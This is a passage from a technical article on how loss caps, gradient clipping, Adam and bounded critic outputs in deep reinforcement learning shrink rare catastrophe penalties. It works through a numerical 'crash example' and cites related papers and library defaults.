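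Squared error with Adam gave the best results, far better than the usual DQN pairing of Huber loss and RMSProp. But with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error, which may explain why the designers of DQN chose it. The paper plots the gains for each game but gives no overall figure. Squared error also did much better on four small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. In some of these it beat Rainbow, a DQN agent with six added improvements.

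These results are evidence against the idea that a DQN agent needs the Huber loss to train well, but we can learn little from them about large penalties. As Obando-Ceron and Castro note, most Atari experiments clip the rewards, which already removes most outliers. The closest case to a catastrophe penalty was Lunar Lander, one of the small control tasks. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 to 140 for a landing. Squared error did better than the Huber loss there too, but a lander that flies well rarely crashes, so the agent doesn't have to weigh a small, unavoidable chance of disaster against a guaranteed penalty.

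Some programs use a related loss, smooth L1, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) describes as common practice for critics. Smooth L1 is the Huber loss divided by the threshold, so both losses lead the critic to the same value, but raising the threshold changes their gradients differently. At a threshold of 200, an error of 10 produces a gradient of 10 under the Huber loss and 0.05 under smooth L1. With plain gradient descent, the smooth L1 critic would need a step size 200 times as large to learn at the same speed.

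### Matching the threshold to the rewards

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, trained robot arms while a person watched and took over when something went wrong. The robot received +10 for completing the task, and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before the person took over. The critic estimated quantiles of the return with a version of the Huber loss. The researchers set the threshold κ to 10, the size of the success reward, because they expected a threshold of 1 to weaken the signal from rare successes.

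Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on a simulated box-arranging task, with three runs per setting. Going back to κ = 1 cut the success rate by 30.7% and reduced the number of safety violations. They explain that the lower cap slowed learning from the +10 rewards, which left the robot too cautious to finish the task.

The penalties of −1 were too small for either cap to affect. A cap most weakens the outcomes that are largest in magnitude, so it made this robot too cautious but would make an agent facing a −1000 crash too bold. Setting κ to the success reward therefore works only if success is the largest outcome in magnitude. With a success reward of 10 and the crash example's penalty, this setting would give the risky action a value of about −0.10.

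*D-SPEAR* (2026), another method for robot manipulation, instead sets a low threshold of 0.1 to make the critic less sensitive to rare large errors. With uniform sampling, a critic with that threshold would learn a value of −0.001 for the risky action. D-SPEAR also trains the critic more often on transitions with large errors, which offsets part of the effect of the low threshold.

### Capping the average error

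Patterson and colleagues avoid the bias by applying the Huber function to each state's average error instead of to each sampled error. In the crash example, the average error at an estimate of q is −10 − q. This is zero at q = −10, and the Huber function is smallest at zero, so the critic learns −10 whatever the threshold. The frequent errors of +10 and the rare errors of −990 cancel in the average before the cap can shrink either. With a separate table entry for each state, the critic can bring the average error to zero in every state.

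A network with limited capacity can't do this, so the choice of loss determines which states get accurate estimates. Patterson and colleagues computed the solutions for several small problems. In HardAlias-2, two states share a single feature, so one weight determines both values. The agent passes through the first state once and then stays in the second for a long time. Squared error emphasized the large error in the first state so much that the squared error of the values was about 20 times higher than with the Huber solution.

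Their Outlier problem contains the state mentioned earlier, which has a 1% chance of giving −1000. If the agent survives, it enters the middle of a 49-state random walk that ends with a reward of −1 or +1. The critic represents all 50 states with only five features. The Huber solution was slightly better than the squared-error solution on this problem and slightly worse on two ordinary random walks.

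The score in the Outlier problem weights states by how often the agent visits them, and the agent visits the dangerous state only once per episode. A critic can therefore score well by fitting the random walk and neglecting the only state with a catastrophe. The estimate for that state matters more than the average when checking whether a critic has learned a penalty.

An agent sees only sampled errors, so Patterson and colleagues train a second estimator to predict the average error, and they clip its output. They prove that this method has the same solution as ordinary TD learning if the second estimator can represent the same functions as the critic. They conclude that in that case the Huber function matters mainly during learning and has little effect on the final values.

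Their main algorithm for control, QRC-Huber, updates the critic with the full sampled error and subtracts a correction that depends on the clipped estimate and the next state. When a crash ends the episode, there is no next state, so the correction disappears. In the crash example, QRC-Huber would therefore behave exactly like squared error. It would learn −10, but each crash would move the estimate as far as it does under squared error.

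An alternative version replaces the sampled error with the clipped estimate. This limits the jumps, but the version performed considerably worse in the control experiments, and it keeps the correct mean only if the second estimator is accurate. With a step size of 0.001 for that estimator, the randomness of crashes alone would give its output a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the crash example. Clipping at 1 would still cut more from the crashes than from the uneventful outcomes, so some of the bias would return.

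Patterson and colleagues tested QRC-Huber on five control tasks with 100 runs each. It was among the best algorithms on all five, while DQN did far worse on four, even though they tried 120 settings for DQN and six for QRC-Huber. The same algorithm without the clip did poorly on one of the tasks, Cliff World, where a fall gives a reward of -1000 but doesn't end the episode, so the correction applies. On the five miniature Atari games, with scores scaled between 0 and 1, QRC-Huber averaged 0.53, the version without the clip 0.47 and DQN 0.36. However, no reward in those games exceeds 1.

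The results support capping when the fall is certain and only the ranking of the actions matters. None of the control tasks tested whether the agent would accept a small chance of disaster. Even without large penalties, a threshold of 1 was sometimes too low. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1 and the penalties add up over a long episode, some runs succeeded and others failed with thresholds below 2.

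### Sampling large errors more often

Prioritised replay samples a transition with error δ with probability proportional to |δ|^α, so a larger α favours large errors more strongly. It then multiplies the update by a weight proportional to |δ|^(−αβ) to correct for this uneven sampling. The correction increases from none at β = 0 to complete at β = 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that the combined effect on the average update is the same as sampling uniformly and multiplying each update by |δ|^η, where η = α(1 − β). Crashes have the largest errors, so this partly undoes the Huber cap. In the crash example with κ = 1, suppose the estimate q lies between −1 and 0. An uneventful outcome has an error of size |q| and a crash has an error of about 1000, which the loss caps at 1. The two sides balance when

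0.99 × |q| × |q|^η = 0.01 × 1 × 1000^η

|q|^(1+η) = 1000^η/99

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, η is 0.36. The right-hand side is then about 0.121, which gives q = −0.21. With α = 1 and β = 0, the solution lies below −1, so the formula does not apply. In that case the critic learns the correct value of −10, as shown earlier.

The table compares the Huber loss with squared error under the same sampling.

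| Sampling | η | Value with Huber loss, κ = 1 | Value with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or any α with β = 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −10 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.21 | −33 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 0.6 | −0.75 | −54 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | −10 | −91 |

With squared error, prioritised sampling makes the critic too pessimistic unless the sampling bias is fully corrected. Fujimoto and colleagues blame this bias towards outliers for the poor results of prioritised replay in continuous control, where most algorithms use squared error.

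With the Huber loss and κ = 1, the risky action's learned value falls below the safe action's −1 only if η is above about 0.67. Unlike with uniform sampling, raising the penalty helps, because a larger error increases how often the critic trains on the crash. But to bring the risky action's value below −1, the penalty would have to exceed about 2,120 at α = 0.6 and β = 0, and about 350,000 at β = 0.4.

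Many programs also raise β to 1 during training. The learned value then drifts from −0.21 back towards −0.01, so a critic that seemed to be learning the penalty early can later lose most of what it learned.

Full prioritisation without correction also reduces the variance of the gradient. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a given average update, the sampled updates vary least when they all have the same size and larger errors are sampled more often. For a critic that has settled at −10, the variance falls 25-fold, from 9,900 with squared error and uniform sampling to about 392, once the gradients are put on the same scale. This keeps the correct mean while avoiding rare, very large updates. The calculation assumes that every priority reflects the current error. Real replay buffers usually store the error from when the transition was last sampled, so the sampling frequencies only approximately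 match the current errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues' variant of prioritised replay uses the Huber loss with κ = 1, drops the correction weights, and sets priorities as if every error below 1 were 1. They also derived a loss that gives the same average update with uniform sampling. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of five locomotion tasks, the two methods scored about 7,900 and 8,300, compared with 6,400 for the unmodified algorithm and 5,600 with ordinary prioritised replay. On Atari, the replay variant beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of ten games.

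Neither benchmark tests a rare catastrophe penalty. At α = 0.6, both variants would value the risky action at about −0.64, slightly further from its true value than the −0.75 from uncorrected prioritised replay. This is because they remove a bias towards outliers that made the estimate more accurate in this example.

### Thresholds that grow with the data

Statisticians also control the bias by starting with a low threshold and raising it as data accumulate. Early on, the low threshold prevents a single extreme value from ruining the estimate. With more data, the average becomes reliable enough that the threshold can rise, which reduces the bias.

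*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea, known as adaptive Huber regression, to an agent that chooses its own data. It begins with linear bandits, where each round is a single choice, as in the crash example, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. The noise in the reward must have a mean of zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The variance is finite when ε = 1, as in the crash example, but can be infinite when ε is smaller.

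The method divides the error in round t by σ, a measure of the size of the noise, and applies the Huber loss with the threshold

τ = τ₀ × √(1 + w²)/w × t^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))

Here w measures how uncertain the estimate still is for the chosen action. It shrinks as the agent gathers relevant data, which raises the threshold. The last factor makes the threshold grow further when the variance may be infinite, and equals 1 when ε = 1.

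If an agent keeps trying the risky action, w falls roughly as 1/√t, so the threshold grows roughly as τ₀√t. If τ₀ = 1 and σ is the true standard deviation of the reward, about 99.5, the threshold in the original reward units passes 990 after about 100 tries, around the time the agent should expect its first crash. From then on, the error from a crash is no longer capped when the estimate is near its correct value.

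The method depends on a good value for σ. If the designer set it to 1, perhaps after looking only at runs without a crash, the cap would need about 980,000 tries to reach 990. The bandit algorithm requires the size of the noise in each round or an upper bound on it, which a designer can calculate from the penalty and its probability.

For tasks with many steps, Huang and colleagues assume that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They use Huber regression only for the immediate reward and a weighted squared error for the value of the next state, so the cap never acts on bootstrapped targets. They also assume that the random part of the reward is independent of the next state. A crash that ends the episode breaks this assumption, because the penalty and the ending always occur together.

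Their main result bounds the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over K episodes grows no faster than the larger of K^(1/(1+ε)) and √K. With finite variance, both equal √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In the crash example, an agent whose critic has κ fixed at 1 keeps choosing the risky action and loses an average of 9 points per episode, however long it trains.

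Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, partly using an earlier lower bound for linear bandits. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) points out that the proof of that bound used noise that grows with the number of features. So better rates may be possible when the noise stays fixed.

The original method has to store all past data and refit the estimate every round. In *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead update the estimate once per round, using only the newest observation. This keeps the computation per round constant and gives the same order of regret. They expect the method to extend to multi-step tasks with linear structure.

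These guarantees don't cover neural-network critics, but a designer can use the same schedule. A low threshold at the start limits the damage from poor bootstrapped estimates, and raising it later lets the critic move to the correct value. Old crashes that are still in the replay buffer then count in full, because they are replayed under the new threshold.

### A rule for choosing κ

Suppose the risky action returns m when nothing goes wrong and −P after a crash, which happens with probability p of at most one half. The safe action is worth g less than m. In the crash example m = 0, P = 1000, p = 0.01 and g = 1. With uniform sampling, a capped critic settles κp/(1 − p) below m, which leads to two thresholds:

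- To rank the safe action first, κ must exceed g(1 − p)/p.
- To learn the exact mean, κ must be at least (1 − p)(P + m).

The table applies both to a penalty of 1000, with m = 0 and g = 1.

| Crash probability | κ must exceed, for the right ranking | κ must be at least, for the exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 995 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 998 |

As the crash becomes rarer, the two thresholds move closer together, so a smaller range of κ caps the error and still leads to the correct choice. The thresholds meet at a crash probability of 0.1%, because the two actions are then equally good. Below the second threshold, the critic learns a fraction κ/[(1 − p)(P + m)] of the true distance between m and the mean. In the crash example, the learned values of the two actions differ by only about 1 when κ = 200, and small estimation errors could erase that difference.

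When the risk recurs, the designer has to add up the shortfall over the whole episode. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a crash at each of 100 steps, the dangerous route has a true value of about −634. If a safe route has a total return of −300, a critic with one-step targets and κ = 200 learns a value of about −202 for the dangerous route and ranks it above the safe one. κ must be above 297 for the critic to rank the routes correctly.

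Designers rarely know the crash probability p in advance, and it usually differs from state to state. The safest choice is then to set κ to the largest difference between any two returns the task can produce, which is 1000 in the crash example. This works for every value of p, and also when ordinary returns vary widely, a case where the formulas above don't hold. The Huber loss then acts like squared error whenever the estimates lie within the range of possible returns, and still caps the update when a bootstrapped estimate is far outside it. If the program divides the rewards by a constant, κ should be divided by the same constant.

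## Setting gradient clipping and other limits on update size

A critic trained with squared error can still overvalue the risky action, because many programs limit the size of the update after computing the loss, usually by gradient clipping. Clipping normally acts on the gradient of a whole batch, so its effect depends on the batch size as well as the limit. With one library's default settings, a simple critic in the crash example learns a value of about −0.45 instead of −10.

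### Clipping by norm and by component

The gradient contains one number for each weight in the network, and its norm is the length of that list treated as a vector. Clipping by norm leaves a gradient g alone if its norm is at most c, and otherwise scales it down to length c:

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g

Clipping by norm keeps the direction of the gradient. Clipping by component limits each component to between −c and c, which can change the direction because it shrinks the large components and leaves the small ones as they are. For a critic with a single weight, the two methods are the same.

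Most programs average the gradients over the batch and then clip the average. The alternative is to clip each sample's gradient before averaging. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) describes this as standard in training that protects the privacy of individual records. For a one-weight critic, clipping each sample's gradient has the same effect as using a Huber loss whose threshold κ equals the clipping threshold c.

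When a program clips the average gradient, one crash also weakens the signal from every other sample in its batch. Suppose the estimate is 0 and a batch of 64 contains one crash. The crash contributes 1000/64, or about 15.6, to the average gradient. With c = 0.5, the program multiplies the whole gradient by about 0.03, so the corrections from the other 63 samples shrink to about 3% of their usual size, even if they concern unrelated states. The gradient from a batch without a crash may keep its full size.

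The actor can lose part of its learning signal in the same way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, collects new experience, trains on it for several passes and then discards it. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's standard PPO code, which joins the gradients of the actor and the critic into one vector and clips its norm at 0.5. The PPO code in Stable Baselines3, an open-source library, does the same by default. When a crash makes the critic's gradient very large, clipping therefore also shrinks the actor's update on the batch containing the crash it should learn to avoid.

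### Clipping with and without noise

If every batch gives the exact gradient, clipping only slows learning. It keeps the gradient's direction, and the gradient eventually becomes shorter than c as the critic improves. Koloskova and colleagues prove this for several classes of problem. When a crash is certain, with a step size of 0.001 and c = 0.5, each update moves the estimate by at most 0.0005, so reaching −990 takes 1.98 million updates, compared with about 4,600 without clipping.

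Noise can make individual gradients large even where their average is zero, and clipping then changes the average. Koloskova and colleagues prove that clipped training reduces the norm of the true gradient to the order of min{σ, σ²/c}, where σ² is the variance of the gradient. They also prove that no better general guarantee is possible, even with smaller steps. Their proof uses a problem with the same form as the crash example, in which a sample pulls the estimate towards −a with a small probability and towards 0 otherwise.

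In the crash example, the true gradient is q + 10, so its norm is the distance from the correct value. For single samples, σ is about 99.5. With c = 0.5, the formula gives 99.5, while the actual error is just under 10. With c = 500, it gives 19.8, while the actual error is about 4.95. The formula describes the worst case among all noise with the same variance, up to a constant factor, so it can't predict the error of a particular critic. For noise with two fixed outcomes, the bias disappears once c is about as large as a.

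### The crash example in batches

In this example, the critic has one weight, its estimate q for the risky action, and every sample in the batch comes from that action. The loss is ½δ² and the clipping limit is c = 0.5. Both are defaults in Stable Baselines3's PPO, which also uses batches of 64. The calculation leaves out the actor and the optimiser.

A batch of B samples with k crashes has a mean target of −1000k/B, so its gradient is q + 1000k/B. For B = 64, the chance of no crash is 0.99⁶⁴, or 52.6%. If q is between −0.5 and 0, such a batch has the gradient q, which is within the limit. Any batch with a crash has a gradient of at least 15.1, which the program cuts to 0.5. Learning settles where the average is zero:

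0.526 × q + 0.474 × 0.5 = 0

q = −0.45

For B = 256, each crash lowers the batch mean by about 3.9. A batch has zero or one crash with probability 27.4%, two with probability 25.4% and three or more with probability 47.2%. Near q = −8, a batch with at most one crash pulls the estimate up with the full 0.5, and a batch with three or more pulls it down with the full 0.5. Only batches with exactly two crashes, whose mean is −7.81, stay within the limit:

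0.274 × (−0.5) + 0.254 × (q + 7.81) + 0.472 × 0.5 = 0

q = −8.2

The same steps give the values for other batch sizes.

| Batch size | Batches without a crash | Median batch mean | Value learned (correct: −10) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | −0.005 | Risky |
| 32 | 72% | 0 | −0.19 | Risky |
| 64 | 53% | 0 | −0.45 | Risky |
| 128 | 28% | −7.8 | −7.9 | Safe |
| 256 | 8% | −7.8 | −8.2 | Safe |
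| 512 | 0.6% | −9.8 | −9.7 | Safe |

When the clipping threshold c is small, clipping cuts almost every batch gradient to the same length, so the learned value settles close to the median of the batch means. Similarly, a Huber critic with a small threshold learns roughly the median target.

*SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this by showing that several known forms of clipping are special cases of a method that tracks the median gradient across updates. The median of several block averages is called a median-of-means, and outliers can't move it far unless they affect about half the blocks. Here the blocks are batches and the outliers are crashes, so the critic learns little of the crash penalty until about half the batches contain a crash.

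In the crash example, the settling point jumps from −0.49 to −14.0 between batch sizes of 68 and 69, because the median batch goes from no crash to one crash, and one crash in 69 samples is more than the true rate. Near the switch, the upward and downward pulls on the estimate are almost equal, so a real critic would drift for a long time before settling. If only half of the samples in a batch of 64 come from the risky action, fewer batches contain a crash and the estimate settles at −0.38.

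In a neural network, the limit applies to the error multiplied by ∇Q, the gradient of the critic's output. If ∇Q has a length of 8 and is the same for every sample, a limit of 0.5 caps the average error at about 0.06. With batches of 64, the estimate then settles near −0.06.

### When the bias disappears

Three papers from 2026 give conditions under which training with clipping still reaches the correct answer. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) covers networks large enough to fit all their training data. It assumes that the mean squared gradient of single samples is at most ρ times the squared norm of the true gradient, so every sample's gradient must be zero at the optimum. Under this assumption, clipping leaves no bias at any threshold c if the batch size is at least 72(ρ − 1).

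A crash that is certain to happen can meet this condition, because a critic can fit the target of −1000 exactly. If the crash happens only by chance, the individual gradients at q = −10 are −10 and 990, so the condition can't be met. A network could still fit a fixed set of past attempts by memorising which ones crashed, but it wouldn't have learned how likely the next attempt is to crash.

When the condition fails, Lobanov and Koloskova's bound leaves an error of order σ/√B + σ²/(cB). This error shrinks as the batch grows, unlike the earlier bound for clipped batches. For c = 0.5, the second term is about 309 at a batch size of 64 and 77 at 256, again far above the actual errors of 9.5 and 1.8. The bound supports using larger batches but is too loose to show how large they must be.

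*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) instead assumes that no single gradient differs from the true gradient by more than a fixed amount. If the clipping limit exceeds that amount and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, training converges to the right answer with probability one, even with extra random noise in the updates. In the crash example that amount is 990, which is also the level the Huber threshold had to reach to give an exact mean.

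Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, compare the two kinds of training when the final answer is the average of the weights over the whole run. They prove that a fixed limit can shift the answer when the noise is lopsided, and that limits which grow at a suitable rate with the planned length of the run can preserve the unclipped result. For noise with finite variance, their rule for balancing bias against protection is

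λ = G√(N/ln(4/δ))

where N is the number of updates, G bounds the root-mean-square gradient and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With G = 100 and δ = 0.05, λ exceeds 990 for any run longer than about 430 single-sample updates. For runs of ordinary length, the rule would therefore leave the crash gradient unclipped near the correct value.

They also tested a fixed limit, chosen on separate runs, on predicting clicks from logged data. It reduced the largest errors at a medium number of updates, but unclipped training did better in longer runs. A designer who tunes the limit on short trial runs could therefore choose one that harms the full run.

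### A limit that grows during training

The schedule in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* raises the limit within a single run. At update t, the algorithm computes the gradient from one transition and discards it if its norm exceeds the limit b_t. It also keeps the weights of its linear critic within a fixed distance of zero.

As with Huang and colleagues' growing Huber threshold, the rewards need a finite moment of order 1 + p, with p = 1 when the variance is finite. With u as a bound on the expected value of ‖g‖^(1+p), the basic schedule is

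b_t = (ut)^(1/(1+p))

After T updates, the mean squared error of the averaged critic is of order T^(−p/(1+p)). If none of the critic's features is redundant, the limit b_t = t with shrinking step sizes improves this to about T^(−p). At p = 1 the two rates are 1/√T and roughly 1/T, matching earlier results for bounded rewards. Heavier tails slow learning. Under the basic schedule, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many updates at p = 1 and about 3,200 times as many at p = 0.4. The proofs assume that the critic can represent the true values exactly.

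In the crash example p is 1 and u is about 10,000, so the limit b_t is about 100√t. It passes 990 after about 98 tries of the risky action, about as soon as Huang and colleagues' threshold does with the right σ. A crash before then may have no effect, but later ones count in full. The limit has to grow, because with a fixed limit below 990, an algorithm that discards large updates would never learn from a crash, like the program that clips the error inside the loss.

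### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

Very large gradients also occur in training without a catastrophe penalty. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson et al., 2021) measured PPO's gradients on eight simulated control tasks. Extreme values became more prominent in the gradients of both the actor and the critic as training went on. On the first update after each round of data collection, the extremes came from the advantages, which are the differences between how well an action turned out and the critic's estimate.

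The negative advantages were the main cause, and the positive ones had no extreme values. Garg and colleagues conclude that the critic tended to overestimate the value of actions that then went badly. A rare crash also produces a large negative advantage, even when the critic's estimate is correct.

Garg and colleagues then clipped the negative advantages at a limit tuned for each task, which improved performance on five of the eight tasks. In these tasks the extreme values mostly hindered learning. With a catastrophe penalty, the same clipping would remove much of the information about the crash that the actor needs.

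They also replaced all of PPO's clipping with a median-of-means, which splits each batch into blocks, averages the gradient in each and takes a median of the averages. On seven tasks this did much better than PPO without clipping and nearly as well as standard PPO. Like strong clipping, though, it can keep a rare crash from affecting the update. With 64 samples in eight blocks, at least four blocks would need to contain a crash before it could affect the median, which happens in about one batch in 500.

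### How Adam limits each step

Most deep reinforcement learning programs pass the clipped gradient to the optimiser Adam, which imposes a limit of its own. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. Leaving out small corrections, and with the usual settings, each update is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

weight ← weight − αm/√v

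Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m and √v by 100, so Adam's step doesn't change. If the gradients keep the same size and sign, each step is about α. After a long period of near-zero gradients, a single huge gradient moves a weight by at most about 3.2α in one step, and by about 32α in total as m decays. At α = 0.0003, the default in Stable Baselines3's PPO, the total is about 0.01, whether the penalty is −1000 or −1,000,000. At the same α, a critic with one weight would need about 3.3 million updates to get within 1% of a penalty of −1000 that always occurs. A network can get there faster because many weights change its output together.

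Adam doesn't undo the bias from clipping. It cancels a factor that scales all gradients equally, but clipping is applied before Adam and shrinks the gradients from batches with crashes more than the others. Koloskova and colleagues also caution that Adam and clipped training are related but not equivalent, so results for one don't carry over directly to the other.

Adam itself biases the estimate when crashes are very rare, because a crash increases v and so reduces the step it causes. In the crash example, with single-sample updates and no clipping, the effect is small and the estimate settles near −9.5. But a crash's contribution to v halves in about 700 updates. If a penalty of −100,000 arrives exactly once every 10,000 updates, the correct value is still −10, but v shrinks so much between crashes that the uneventful updates take much larger steps, and the estimate settles at about −0.3.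 Changing v's decay rate from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes each crash's contribution last longer and brings the estimate to about −7.7. Larger batches also help, because more updates then include a crash.

### PPO's value clipping

Some PPO programs also limit how far the critic's estimate can move during one round of training. Engstrom and colleagues give the loss used in OpenAI's code:

max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²]

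V_old is the estimate before the round began, and ε is the same limit that PPO uses for its policy, often 0.2. Suppose V_old is 0 and the target is −1000. Once V falls below −0.2, the second square stays at 999.8², which is larger than the first, so the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Momentum or updates for other states can push V slightly past −0.2, but otherwise it moves by at most 0.2 per round. V therefore needs about 4,950 rounds to come within 1% of −1000, when that outcome is certain. With 2,048 steps of experience per round, the default in Stable Baselines3, that is about 10 million steps.

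If the crash is random, the critic's estimate depends on how many risky attempts each round contains. With 2,048 attempts, the average return in a round is usually close to −10, and the estimate settles near −9.8. With 32 attempts, 72% of the rounds contain no crash. If each round trains long enough to use its full allowance, the estimate moves up by as much as 0.2 in those rounds and down by 0.2 in the others. It then averages about −0.12, which makes the risky action look nearly harmless.

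Libraries differ on whether to clip values. The older Stable Baselines clipped them by default, with the same limit as the policy, following OpenAI's code. Stable Baselines3 leaves value clipping off by default. Its *PPO* page describes it as one of several modifications that OpenAI didn't document, and warns that the limit depends on the scale of the rewards. When clipping is on, the loss uses only the squared error of the clipped estimate, without taking the maximum of the clipped and unclipped errors. An estimate that has moved more than ε then has a gradient of zero even if it moved in the wrong direction, whereas the version with the maximum would pull it back.

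There is little evidence that value clipping helps. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Value clipping hurt performance at every limit they tried. The Huber loss also did worse than squared error on all five tasks, whatever its threshold. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of PPO's implementation details in every combination on two tasks. They found that three mattered significantly, but value clipping wasn't one of them.

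### Choosing a gradient limit

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that gradient clipping gave a small improvement and that the exact limit made little difference. Their tasks had no rare, very large penalty like the one in the crash example, where the limit matters a great deal. The table shows the value a one-weight critic learns with batches of 64 samples, all from the risky action.

| Gradient limit c | Value learned (correct: −10) | Preferred action |
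|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.45 | Risky |
| 1.1 | −1.0 | Tie |
| 5 | −4.5 | Safe |
| 10 | −7.7 | Safe |
| 20 | −9.2 | Safe |
| 50 | −10.0 | Safe |

A limit of 50 is enough because a batch of 64 rarely contains more than three crashes. For a network, the designer has to multiply these limits by the typical length of ∇Q.

Dividing the rewards by a constant has the same effect as raising c by that factor. OpenAI's PPO code divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. If the agent always takes the risky action and each episode lasts one step, the divisor is about 100, so a limit of 0.5 acts like a limit of 50 in the original units. This works better than dividing by the average absolute reward, which is only about 10 here, because a rare crash raises the standard deviation much more. The divisor still depends on how often crashes occur, and falls to about 10 if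 the agent takes the risky action only once in 100 tries. The same code then clips the scaled rewards, usually at 5 or 10. With a divisor of about 100, a limit of 5 would cut the crash penalty in half.

In Stable Baselines3, a designer can also lower the factor that multiplies the critic's loss. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the critic's gradient 100 times smaller before clipping. If the critic has its own network, Adam cancels this change, so the critic learns about as fast as before. The critic's gradient from a crash also takes up less of the shared gradient limit, so clipping reduces the actor's update less.

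## Bounding the critic's output or its targets

Longer training can overcome a cap on updates when a crash is certain, but it can't overcome a floor. Designers create a floor in three ways:

- A squashing output passes the network's final number, u, through a function with a limited range. With V = 10·tanh(u), the estimate stays between −10 and 10. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), keeps it between 0 and 1.
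- A hard clip on the output uses u unchanged inside the range and the nearest limit outside it, as in V = min(10, max(−10, u)).
- Target clipping leaves the output free but limits the numbers the critic trains towards, so a crash target of −1000 becomes −10.

### Limiting the mean or limiting each outcome

Suppose a designer bounds only the critic's output in the crash example. The crash targets are still −1000, and squared error still pulls the estimate towards the mean target of −10. The critic can learn that value if its floor is below −10. With a floor of −5, it would settle at −5, which is half the correct value but still below the safe action's −1.

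Target clipping limits each target before the critic averages them. With a floor of −10, each crash counts as −10, so the critic learns a value of 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1. The agent then takes the risky action, even though the correct value is no lower than the floor.

| Floor | Value learned with a bounded output | Value learned with clipped targets | Preferred action with clipped targets |
|---|---|---|---|
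| −5 | −5 | −0.05 | Risky |
| −10 | −10 | −0.1 | Risky |
| −50 | −10 | −0.5 | Risky |
| −100 | −10 | −1 | Tie |
| −200 | −10 | −2 | Safe |
| −1000 | −10 | −10 | Safe |

With a bounded output, any floor below −1 gives the right ranking. With clipped targets, the floor must be below −100, the threshold worked out earlier. Raising the penalty to −1,000,000 does not change the column for clipped targets.

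A bounded output has this advantage only if the penalty arrives as an immediate reward. In the earlier skid example, the target for the risky action includes the critic's estimate of the skid's value, so with a floor of −10 both designs value the risky action at about −0.1.

### Saturation

Near the ends of its range, tanh is almost flat, so the output is saturated and changes in u barely move it. The slope of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u), which is 1 in the middle of the range. At V = −9.9 it is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. This small slope reduces both the gradient that changes u and the effect of that change on V. If u is the critic's only weight, the same error moves the estimate about 2,500 times less at −9.9 than at 0.

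Learning slows sharply as the estimate nears the floor. If the bounded critic trains on the exact mean target of −10 with a step size of 0.001, it needs about 13,000 updates to come within 1% of the target, compared with 4,600 for an unbounded critic. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes another 1.2 million updates, compared with 2,300 for the unbounded critic.

A saturated critic is also slow to recover, and with real targets a single crash can saturate it. At V = 0, a crash gives an error of −1000 and the slope of V is 10, so one update lowers u by 0.001 × 1000 × 10 = 10. The estimate drops to −10 (to seven decimal places), whereas an unbounded critic's estimate would drop only to −1. Uneventful outcomes would then take about 600 million updates to bring the bounded estimate back. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most programs use, the slope rounds to zero, so the estimate never recovers unless updates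 for other states happen to change u.

In the crash example, the critic happens to get stuck at the correct value. But if the crash happened only once in a million tries, the correct value would be −0.001, and the first crash would still leave the estimate at −10. Saturation can therefore make an agent too cautious, while clipped targets make it too bold. Clipping the targets as well as squashing the output prevents the jump to −10, but the critic then learns a value of −0.1 again.

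Saturation can also weaken the actor's training. In many algorithms for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the actor follows the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the action. That gradient is proportional to the slope of the squashing function, which at V = −9.9 is about 2% of its value in the middle of the range. The actor then learns little about which change of action would lead away from the danger.

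One remedy is to penalise large values of u. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) does this for a robot-control actor with a tanh output, adding the square of u to the actor's loss to prevent saturation. The same term in a critic's loss would keep the gradient from vanishing, but it would also pull every estimate towards the middle of the range.

A hard clip has a slope of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. If the lower bound is −10 and the unclipped output u falls to −12, the clipped output is −10 and the gradient is zero, even if every later target is 0. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) therefore does not clip the critic that trains the actor. It clips only the target network's estimates, which need no gradient.

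### How bootstrapping spreads the loss

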